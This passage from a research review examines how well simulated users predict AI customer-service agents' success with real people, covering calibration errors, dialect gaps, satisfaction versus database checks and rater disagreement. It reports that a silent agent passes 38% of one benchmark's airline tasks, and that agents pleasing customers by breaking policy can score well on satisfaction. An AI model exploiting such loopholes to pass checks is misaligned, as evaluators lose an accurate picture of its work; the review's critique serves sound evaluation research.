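Part of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people, because the simulated success rates come from the same five runs that were used to sort the tasks into bands. If the agent completes a task one time in five on average, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest band with a success rate of zero. New runs of such tasks with the same simulated user would give a higher rate on average (regression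 to the mean).

A rough correction assumes that the tasks' true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A task with c successes in n runs then has an expected chance of success of (c + 1) / (n + 2), which is 1/7 (14%) for no successes in five runs and 4/7 (57%) for three in five. This correction reduces the gap on the hardest tasks from 31 points to about 17, but the gap in the 60% band only from 21 points to 18.

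Both gaps remain after the correction, but neither is firmly established. Each band contains three tasks, so its simulated success rate is based on 15 conversations. Under the same assumption, the standard error is about 7 points in the hardest band and 10 in the other, not counting any noise in the human results. Confirming the pattern would require more tasks and new simulated runs after the tasks are sorted.

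The same noise affects Seshadri and colleagues' test of the prompt. They told the simulated user to use words such as "please" and "sorry" sparingly, repeated the five runs, and found that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different band. They take this as a sign that measured difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if the tasks' true chances of success are evenly spread, repeating the runs with an unchanged prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

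### Different customers, different gaps

The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent did worse with the Black speakers at every age. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last column compares each group with the same simulated users.

| Participants | Age | Success rate | Outcome calibration error |
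|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English of that age took part. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

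The agent chose the right action but filled in wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other possible differences between the groups, such as how they read the task instructions.

The simulated success rate of 50.0% almost exactly matches the real rate for one group of Americans and is more than ten points too high for the other. A company could therefore measure its simulator's error carefully with one set of customers and still misjudge the agent for another. Changing the simulated user's persona does not reliably fix this. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Lagos or Nairobi, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for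 Kenyans. Some of that change is probably noise, because they sorted the tasks again each time.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

Zhou and colleagues covered many more tasks with a much stronger agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups, totalling 451 people, worked through the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the most lenient simulator, so at a pass mark of 70% it would have failed with people but passed with that simulator.

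Zhou and colleagues also reduced the noise in the bands by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success over all the simulated users, so one simulator's chance results have little effect on which band a task falls into. They then calculated each simulator's outcome calibration error against each group of people. The errors ranged from 0.081 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.339 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 24 of the 31 were between 0.10 and 0.19.

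Comparing the groups of people with one another also gave an outcome calibration error of 0.081. Chance alone could produce an error of this size, so it may not measure how much human populations really differ. Suppose that the 165 tasks fell evenly into five bands of 33, and that two groups had the same 63.6% chance of success on every task. The difference between their success rates in one band would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.636 × 0.364 / 33), or 0.12. The average absolute difference would be about 0.8 times that, which gives an outcome calibration error of about 0.09.

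A simulator with an error of 0.08 did as well as this study can detect, and its true error may be anywhere from zero to several points. The typical simulator, with an error above 0.10, did somewhat worse than a new group of people would have done. GPT-3.5-turbo's shortfall is far too large to be due to chance.

The error also depends on which agent is being tested. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the error of GPT-3.5-turbo as the simulated user fell from 0.339 to 0.105. The human results still came from GPT-5.2, so the lower figure does not mean that GPT-3.5-turbo had become realistic. It does suggest that changing the agent can greatly alter success with a given simulated user, so a company could not safely reuse an error measured with an earlier agent.

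### Why agents do better with simulated users

One retail task shows how differently a real and a simulated customer can behave. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human participant typed only a name and postcode. When the lookup failed, the participant gave a user ID, then replied "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences who it was and that it had forgotten the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

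The averages show the same pattern. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It was also about twice as likely to express uncertainty, and it suggested another approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. People more often stuck to their point or complained. One person told the agent twice, in two words, that it had the wrong reservation. In the same situation, GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to that reservation.

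Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for agents. Simulated users plausibly make the task easier by giving complete details, which the agent then does not have to ask for, and by being ready to try something else when the agent gets stuck. Their politeness probably matters less. The study did not vary one behaviour at a time, so it does not show how much each contributes to the extra successes. Its counts of complaints and changes of approach also cover all user turns, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent.

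To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues calculate a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts concern behaviour: style, the release of information, clarification and reactions to errors. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's rate of polite turns scores 48 by this formula, and its rate of very short messages scores 7. The fifth part of the index is 100 × (1 − outcome calibration error), and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the unweighted average of the six parts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the simulators, at 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

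A simulator can score high on the index without giving an accurate success rate, because only one of the index's six parts measures that accuracy. If the outcome calibration error rises from 0.08 to 0.17, the score falls by only 1.5 points. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with an error of 0.172, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 but had the lowest error. Claude's style was very unlike a person's, but the agent succeeded with it about as often as with people. Claude would therefore have been the better of the two for judging whether an agent meets a pass mark. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the parts separately.

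### Attempts to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it was polite in 28% of turns, down from 44% and closer to the 11% for people, and it gave less of its information at the start. But it expressed too much uncertainty, used even more dashes and showed no more emotion than before. The outcome calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. These figures are noisier than the main results, and the smaller sample pushes the measure up; over all 165 tasks, GPT-5-mini's error was only 0.102. Even so, the experiment suggests that a simulated user can become more like a person in several ways without bringing the success rate closer to the one with real people.

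The four models trained to imitate people did not help either. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, and their outcome calibration errors ranged from 0.109 to 0.220. Zhou and colleagues think the success rate was lower more likely because these models could not follow the instructions for a complicated role than because they were more realistic than ordinary simulators, which are too easy. The models' low scores on the behavioural measures support this explanation. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. An agent is unlikely to succeed with a customer who does that, but its failure does not show how it would do with a person.

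More recent methods start from records of real conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) introduced CUE, which encodes a conversation as a list of numbers and converts the list into written instructions for whichever model plays the user. CUE can also generate new lists to simulate users who are not copies of anyone on record. RealUserSim, another method from 2026, extracts a written profile from each real conversation. Its own tests measure how simulated users communicate, including their style and pacing, but not whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real people.

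Kantharuban and Mueller did compare success rates, using 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The success rate with real people was 0.61. The table shows how far the success rate was from that figure when three models played the user with newly generated or sampled personas, or with no persona.

| Model playing the user | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
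|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

CUE clearly improved results with Gemini, barely changed them with GPT-5.4 Mini and worsened them with Llama. No method was always best, and the plain simulator often did as well as the elaborate ones. Even the smallest distance in the table is large enough to matter to the company whose pass mark is 0.80 and whose agents are ten points apart.

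These distances are gaps in overall success, so opposite errors on easy and hard tasks can cancel, and the figures aren't comparable with the outcome calibration errors from Zhou and colleagues. To check individual cases, Kantharuban and Mueller encoded each participant's finished conversation, had the simulated version of that person attempt the same task, and recorded whether the two outcomes agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, CUE scored 0.62 with Gemini. A simulator with the right overall success rate but randomly distributed failures would score about 0.50. So CUE is only a little better than chance at predicting which conversations will fail, even in the setting that suits it best.

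Kantharuban and Mueller also found that natural behaviour and accurate outcomes could come apart. With Gemini playing the user, a method called PPol got the highest score for naturalness on one measure, 0.89, but missed the human success rate by 0.34. (That measure favours PPol, whose developers had used the same list of behaviours to build it. A second test of naturalness put CUE slightly ahead.)

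In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to play the user. They first trained it to predict a person's next message, using 21 million examples, and then added 2,155 conversations in which people had reported what they were thinking. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 difficult behaviours at suitable moments, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements once the agent has made progress. The larger, nine-billion-parameter version had an outcome calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 to 0.208 for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 in the same role.

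This is the best reported result so far, and better than the 0.081 between groups of people, but the simulated and human results probably come from different agents. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the agent and give its success rate with real users as 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues found the same rate for the older GPT-5.2, and the scores for agreement between groups of people also match theirs, so the human results are probably from their study.

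GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 82.4% to 84.4% with users simulated by the three leading models. Phan and colleagues attribute these high rates to simulated users who are too easy to deal with, but some of the excess could come from GPT-5.5's greater ability. If so, a simulator that lowered its success rate to 63.6% would be harder to deal with than real people are. Testing this would require people to try the same tasks with GPT-5.5. The paper's version of the User-Sim Index also leaves out the part based on ratings, so MIMESIS's score of 80.2 does not show that it has overtaken DeepSeek, which scored 76.0.

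### Members of the public seeking medical advice

A randomised study from Oxford found a wider gap outside customer service. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care they should seek. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any other source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who talked to the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group.

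The researchers then had a language model play the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. That rate was much closer to the human result than the rate from a test with no user, but it was still more than 25 points too high, and the simulated results did not predict where people would fail. People failed partly because, as in the shopping tasks, they often left out details that the model needed. They also did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions, which a test that scores only the model's side of the conversation would miss.

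### Participants who play a role

The people in these three studies were paid to act as users, following written instructions. They had no real order to return or illness to treat. It is hard to know whether this raises or lowers the success rate.

Real customers have some advantages over people given a script, because they know what they bought and what they want. Seshadri and colleagues held the user alone responsible for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users. Some of those people may have misread their instructions, whereas real customers have no instructions to misread. But real customers can lose patience, change their minds or leave.

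Quality control may also remove some of the people who are hardest to serve. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each participant had played the part and kept only the conversations it passed. When they checked GPT-5 against a researcher's labels for 51 conversations, it had rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher labelled acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject confused or careless participants, the agent's 63.6% success rate would overestimate how often it succeeds with ordinary customers.

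In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) objects that role-play cannot reveal whether a person wants to go ahead at all. A participant told to return an air purifier will not decide to keep it. To study real decisions, Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for a grown-up child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

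Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each, gave a language model the real exchange so far and the customer's profile, and asked for the customer's next message. A second model sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy. The simulated messages were keener than the real ones, by an average of 0.09 of a stage for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 for those who did not. These averages treat the steps between stages as equal, but the share of messages in each stage shows the same pattern. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages and considering a purchase in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers. In one example, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked the price.

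Chen then told the simulated customer that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. Its messages became 0.10 of a stage too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant for buyers. The gap between the two errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that a prompt cannot fix the problem because the model does not identify which customers should lose interest.

That conclusion holds simulators to a standard that even a perfect one could not meet. Suppose that 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and that 50 now resist (stage 0) while 50 consider buying (stage 3). Of those who resist, 10 eventually buy, and of those who consider it, 30 do. The real average stage is therefore 1.0 among eventual non-buyers and 2.25 among eventual buyers. A perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time, but because the conversations so far are identical, its average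 would be 1.5 for both groups. It would look too keen for the non-buyers and too reluctant for the buyers, which is the pattern Chen found after changing the prompt.

The average over all customers is a fairer test. About half of the customers in Chen's sample bought, compared with only 28% of all the service's customers. With the results weighted to match that share, the original simulated customers were on average 0.31 of a stage too keen, and those with the new prompt only 0.02. The new prompt therefore seems to have corrected most of the average error in this setting, unlike the prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried. Chen tested single replies rather than complete conversations, so it is unknown whether the new prompt would also give the right number of sales.

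The simulated customers also responded more strongly to sales pitches than real customers did. After a neutral question, real and simulated customers were about equally likely to consider buying, at 3.5% and 4.7%. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% for real customers and 75.2% for simulated ones, using the original prompt. This comparison avoids the difficulty with buyers and non-buyers because it does not divide customers by what they eventually did. An agent that pitches often would probably gain more from such a simulator than one that asks questions.

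## What the evaluator's score measures: satisfaction, task success or database state

Both Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues compared success rates from a program that inspects the database after each conversation. A company could instead ask customers whether they were happy or whether the agent did what they wanted, or have a language model answer either question for them. Each method produces a share of conversations that the company can compare with agent E's pass mark of 0.80, but the meaning of a pass depends on the method.

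Psychologists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, a term Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made standard in a 1955 paper. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. A measure has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) applies the idea to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, noting that users care whether a system can do mathematics and hardly care how it scores on a particular set of problems. Construct validity differs from reliability, which concerns whether repeated measurements agree, so raters can agree closely about something other than what the company wants to know.

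A customer-service agent's score could measure at least three things: how the customer felt about the service, whether the customer believes the task was done, and whether the database ended in the required state. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the agent politely refuses. The customer may be annoyed and will say that the agent did not do what he wanted, but the agent scores 1 on the database check. The reverse happened with Mr Rossi's T-shirt order. Everyone who read the conversation was content with it, but one order that should have been changed was not.

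### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Bodhwani and colleagues, whose test of 25 agents supplied much of the evidence on ranking, also had three people rate 150 conversations from 1 to 7. The raters saw only the messages a customer would have seen and did not know whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate how it felt to be served and to ignore the mechanics. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Ratings by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as people's ratings correlated with one another's. A company that validated its evaluator against human satisfaction would have accepted either model.

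The panel gave 40 of the 150 conversations a rating of 5 or more, which Bodhwani and colleagues count as satisfied. The agent failed the task in 23 of those 40 conversations (57.5%) and in 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). Knowing that the panel was satisfied therefore barely changes the estimated chance of failure, which was 57.3% (86 of 150) across the whole sample.

Readers need the failure rate for the whole sample to interpret the 57.5% failure rate among satisfied customers. If 85% of the whole sample had failed, satisfaction would have been a useful sign of success. Bodhwani and colleagues also test the 57.5% against a ceiling of 20%, which they consider lenient, and find it far higher. That test adds little, since a random selection from the same sample would also have exceeded the ceiling.

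The 57.5% comes from only 40 conversations, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is better evidence. It was −0.147, with an interval of roughly −0.31 to 0.01 if the conversations are independent, which rules out a useful positive relation in this sample. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these had a correlation with success above 0.09. The five ratings mostly moved together, so these additional results add little independent evidence.

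The panel's conversations came from the 12 versions of the Sonnet 4.5 agent, including the four impaired ones. One impaired version had to stop after six steps, always before finishing the task, so its reward was zero. Yet each of its replies seemed helpful as far as it went, and its average human rating was 4.64 out of 7, the second highest of the 12. The other three impaired versions had tight limits on reply length, a fault readers can see, and received the three lowest ratings, between 2.69 and 3.12.

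Those three versions almost never succeeded, so their low ratings should have raised the correlation between satisfaction and success. The correlation was still slightly negative, so if the sample covered the versions about equally, raters must have tended to prefer the failures among the remaining conversations. One likely reason is that some customers ask for things the policy forbids. An agent that gives in fails the check but pleases the customer more than one that refuses and passes.

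### What a judge gains from seeing the task

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate the conversations in two roles. As a shopper, the model was given only the customer's side of the conversation and rated how the conversation felt. As the operations supervisor from the ranking test, it was also given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. A rating of 5 or more again counts as acceptance. For the panel's sample, the model in the table is Opus 4.8.

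| Rater | Conversations | Failures among those accepted | Failures in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | panel's 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | panel's 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as supervisor | panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

With the 25 agents, the risk of failure was half as high when the supervisor approved. That 20.0% can't be compared directly with the panel's 57.5%, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. In the panel's sample, the failure rate was only about ten percentage points lower when the supervisor approved. The 25 agents included some very weak ones, whose failures were probably easier to spot.

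Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on the evidence it receives, not the model's capability. The comparison only partly supports this, because the shopper and the supervisor received different questions as well as different evidence. A model with full access to the tool calls might still have failed to use them if asked only how the conversation felt.

Although the failure rate among accepted conversations was low, the supervisor must have rejected nearly half of the successful ones. It accepted 1,460 of about 3,690 conversations, or 40%, while the agents had succeeded in 60%. A company that treated the share of accepted conversations as its agents' success rate would underestimate that rate by 20 points on average. Some of the rejections may have been deserved, because the supervisor was instructed to penalise faults that don't show up in the database,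 such as acting without the customer's consent. In that case its verdicts measured conduct as well as results, and a pass mark of 0.80 on them would be a stricter standard than 0.80 on the database check.

### Customers who disagree with the check

Bodhwani and colleagues treat the database check as ground truth and conclude that satisfaction is misleading. Zhou and colleagues find a similar mismatch but conclude nearly the opposite, that the check misses much of what people care about.

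After each conversation, their participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They could answer that it had failed, partly succeeded, succeeded or exceeded expectations, or that a policy had prevented it from completing the task and it had clearly explained why. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with zero reward successful, and 33% of those with full reward unsuccessful or only partly successful. If policy refusals count as unsuccessful, then with 495 conversations and a success rate of 63.6%, these percentages correspond to the following counts.

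| Database check | Participant judged it successful | Participant judged it unsuccessful or partly successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 211 | 104 | 315 |
| Zero reward | 127 | 53 | 180 |

Participants judged 67% of the conversations that received full reward from the check successful, slightly less than the 70.6% for conversations that received zero. Their answers and the check disagreed in 231 conversations (47%), about as often as they would have if the two were unrelated. Even so, the overall success rates were close, at 68% by the participants' answers and 63.6% by the check. A company that saw only these totals might conclude that the two methods measured the same thing. With a pass mark of 65%, however, the participants' answers would produce a pass and the check would produce a fail.

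Some of the 104 conversations in the top right of the table may involve no factual dispute. When participants answered that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, the agent received full reward 81% of the time. In those cases, the agent did what it should even though the customer did not get what he wanted.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the same conversations. It rated the quality of the conversations much more generously than people did, and task completion slightly more strictly. Its average rating for how human-like the agent seemed was 1.11 points above people's on a three-point scale, which is more than half the available range. Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its rating for task completion was 0.15 points lower.

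The last difference is measured against what participants believed, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as underestimating actual task success. Those beliefs had so little to do with the database that a stricter evaluator may have been closer to the database check or further from it. The average is also hard to interpret because a well-explained refusal has no obvious place on a scale from failure to exceeding expectations.

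### Mistaken customers or a faulty check

The 127 conversations that participants called successful but the check scored as failures are the most awkward for a company. The participants may have been wrong about results they could not see, or the check may have rejected good results.

A user can be satisfied even when the agent has made a mistake. In one airline conversation from Bodhwani and colleagues, the simulated customer asks for the cheapest business-class round trip on the same dates. The agent reports the new booking and the charges, and the customer thanks it warmly, but the booking does not match the required one. Few customers could detect this without searching the fares themselves. Real people also miss such errors. In a mathematics lesson, a tutor asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one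 player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The student rated the lesson 10 out of 10, while Opus 4.8, in its supervisor role, rated it 1 out of 7.

This explanation fits the panel, who read other people's conversations, better than it fits the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Those participants took part in the conversations themselves, had the task instructions, and could see traces of the agent's tool calls, so they should have noticed if an agent changed one item and forgot the other. The traces would have helped them less in judging whether a fare was the cheapest or whether the airline's policy allowed the change.

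Zhou and colleagues mention the other possibility, that an agent may resolve a request in a valid way missing from the stored answer, but do not count how often this happened. The stored answer also follows the script. If a participant misread the instructions, or accepted a different flight because it seemed fine, the agent could do exactly what that person asked and still score 0. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the company wants to measure how well the agent serves the person in the conversation or the customer in the script. A reviewer with the instructions, the policy and the final database could sort the 127 cases fairly quickly, which would be more useful than calculating another correlation.

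The usual argument for the database check is that it leaves no room for opinion. The check is deterministic when it only compares databases, but an agent can pass it without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In those tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow one, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The empty agent did better on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the check as a rigorous and deterministic criterion that captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it carried out the right actions, but the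 empty agent's results show that a pass does not always mean the agent understood the task.

Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions that a test of agents should meet. *Outcome validity* means that a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A test that the silent agent passes lacks task validity, because that agent leaves the database in the correct state without looking up a ticket or knowing any of the rules. The audit covered ten well-known tests of agents, of which seven failed on outcome validity and seven failed on task validity.

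An agent that stays silent scores 38% on the airline tasks, because 38% of them require no change to the database. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 scored 20% on 50 of these tasks, so both did worse than a silent agent. Current agents score far higher, but the no-change tasks still affect what a pass mark means. An agent that correctly changes nothing on those tasks needs to pass only 68% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.68 ≈ 0.80). That agent would do worse than its score suggests at a company whose customers seldom make impossible requests.

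Customers would notice a silent agent at once, so a satisfaction score can catch a failure that the database check misses, even though satisfaction had no useful relation to the check's results in the panel's sample. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using a satisfaction score only together with a check on the outcome. The silent agent is a good reason to use an outcome check only together with a satisfaction score, too.

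Zhou and colleagues used the version of τ-bench that the audit criticises, so the audit helps to explain some of the disagreement they found between the check and the participants. About 26 of their 165 tasks were impossible, which affected about 78 of the 495 conversations. An agent that correctly refused an impossible task would pass the check but could disappoint the participant, and this could account for many of the 104 conversations with that result. The audit cannot explain the 127 conversations that failed the check but pleased the participant, because the faults that Zhu and colleagues measured in τ-bench make the check too easy to pass.

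Automatic checks can also be too strict. In OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 problems in the browser section no longer worked because websites had changed since the developers wrote the checks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. They advise that the stored answers for any such test include every final state a successful agent could reach. Until someone examines τ-bench's disputed conversations in that way, it remains unknown how many of the 127 were really failures. The published examples point to mistakes by the customers, but the researchers chose them to illustrate such mistakes.

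### When raters reasonably disagree

Asking several people and taking the majority view can settle such cases if there is a right answer that some raters miss, but it works less well if the question allows more than one answer. In the keyboard and thermostat exchange, the agent changed one of the two items and then passed the case to a human. A careful rater could defend either yes or no when asked whether the agent completed the task.

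A single rater may regard several answers to the same item as correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, as distinct from ordinary disagreement between raters. Most studies that compare language-model judges with people still require one answer per item (forced choice). Raters can instead select every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*.

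Forced choice discards information that the company may need. Suppose 100 people judge one conversation. In one case, 40 think only "completed" is reasonable, 30 think only "not completed" is, and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 split evenly, 55 people answer "completed". In another case, 55 people think only "completed" is reasonable and the other 45 think only "not completed" is. The forced-choice results are identical. But if the company fails a conversation whenever at least half of the raters would accept "not completed", the conversation fails in the first case, where 60 would accept it, and passes in the second, where only 45 would.

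Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model of how raters choose, one can recover the response sets from forced-choice answers only if the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same data. A judge can then match people's forced choices well but disagree with them about which answers are reasonable, or agree about which are reasonable but match their forced choices poorly, because it chooses differently when more than one answer seems right.

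They tested how much this matters in 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. The judge that the standard method ranked best was up to 31% worse at its eventual job than the judge their own method selected. For example, in an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity ratings and Mistral Small second from last when judges were scored by agreement with forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when they were scored against response sets.

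The 31% is a worst case that rests partly on assumption. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume various rates at which people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They could measure this rate directly for the judge models. When models rated the fluency of summaries, the chance that a judge which had answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. In the same task, choosing a judge by one common measure of agreement added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. An error of that size in an agent's success rate would be larger than most of the gaps between simulated users and people.

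Disagreement of this kind matters more for task completion, where refusals and half-finished requests are common, than it did for the satisfaction panel. The panel's members agreed well, but their question had little to do with success. Zhou and colleagues removed one source of doubt by giving participants a separate answer for a well-explained refusal. Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing such doubt wherever possible. They also suggest a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. A company that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice answers and response sets for a small part of its data, then estimate how its raters resolve doubtful cases. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

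Guerdan and colleagues leave it to whoever uses the judge to decide how a doubtful case should count, because the right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A bank might count an unclear card cancellation as a failure, since a card that stays active can cost the customer money, but count an unclear answer about opening hours as a success. The bank would need to put these rules in the raters' instructions before collecting the human results it uses to set the pass mark.

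## Ways of validating a simulator against people

Once a company has decided what its score should measure, it needs to know whether its simulated user is enough like its customers for the score to apply to them. Researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s, when they built programs simpler than today's language models to play the caller in training and testing telephone dialogue systems. *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) reviews the ways of checking those programs and finds no generally accepted measure. It lists eight properties that a good measure should have, including that it should work for any task, need no human judges, and predict how well a system will perform with real users.

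### Realism and usefulness

Krisztian Balog and ChengXiang Zhai distinguish how realistic a simulated user is from how useful it is for evaluating systems. Search engine evaluation shows that an unrealistic simulated user can still be useful. Researchers have long compared search engines using test collections, which are fixed sets of queries with lists of the relevant documents. Balog and Zhai's book, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, treats a test collection as a very simplified simulated user. Unlike real people, this user never rewords a query or gives up, but test collections are still standard for comparing systems. However, *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that they are poor at measuring how useful an interactive system is.

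In 2021 Sahiti Labhishetty and Zhai proposed a direct test of usefulness, called tester-based evaluation. Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sim4IA-Bench* that a tester is a set of search systems whose pattern of performance researchers can predict. One might pair an ordinary search engine with a copy that can search only half the documents. The simulated user passes if the ordinary engine does better with it. A company could do the same with its agent by hiding part of the shop's policy from a copy. A pass is stronger evidence if the known difference is subtle, but the test checks only the order of the systems, so both the lenient and the harsh simulator would pass.

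*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested four simulated searchers for both realism and usefulness. Each searcher is a formula for choosing which search results to click. The realism test used a classifier to tell their sessions from 1,257 real ones, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The usefulness test used the searchers to rank ten artificial search systems, which ordered documents by true relevance mixed with different amounts of random noise. The last column gives Kendall's correlation between this ranking of the systems and the ranking based on relevance judgements.

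| Simulated searcher | Classifier's score | Correlation with reference order |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks by position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| The same, but may stop when satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Clicks by position only | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| Stylised imitation of a language model | 0.804 | 0.956 |

The simulated searcher that was easiest to recognise as artificial ranked the search engines most accurately. The one that chose what to click only by position looked more human than two of the others, but its ranking was no better than chance. It tends to click the top result however bad it is, so a good search engine scores almost the same as a poor one.

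Across 48 runs, some on a second collection of searches, success on the classifier test had a correlation of only 0.09 with correct ranking. The similarity in depth between simulated and real clicks had a higher correlation with correct ranking, at 0.43. These figures are rough because the 48 runs repeat the same four formulas with different random seeds, but they are still a good reason not to choose a simulated user merely because it is hard to tell from a person.

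### Five levels of comparison

The narrowest tests give the simulator a real conversation up to some point and compare its next message with what the person wrote. Kruff and colleagues collected 160 real sessions from an academic search engine for this purpose. Simulators make ten guesses at the user's next query, and one measure is how close the guesses are in meaning to the real query. A good result is evidence that the simulator can plausibly continue a real conversation.

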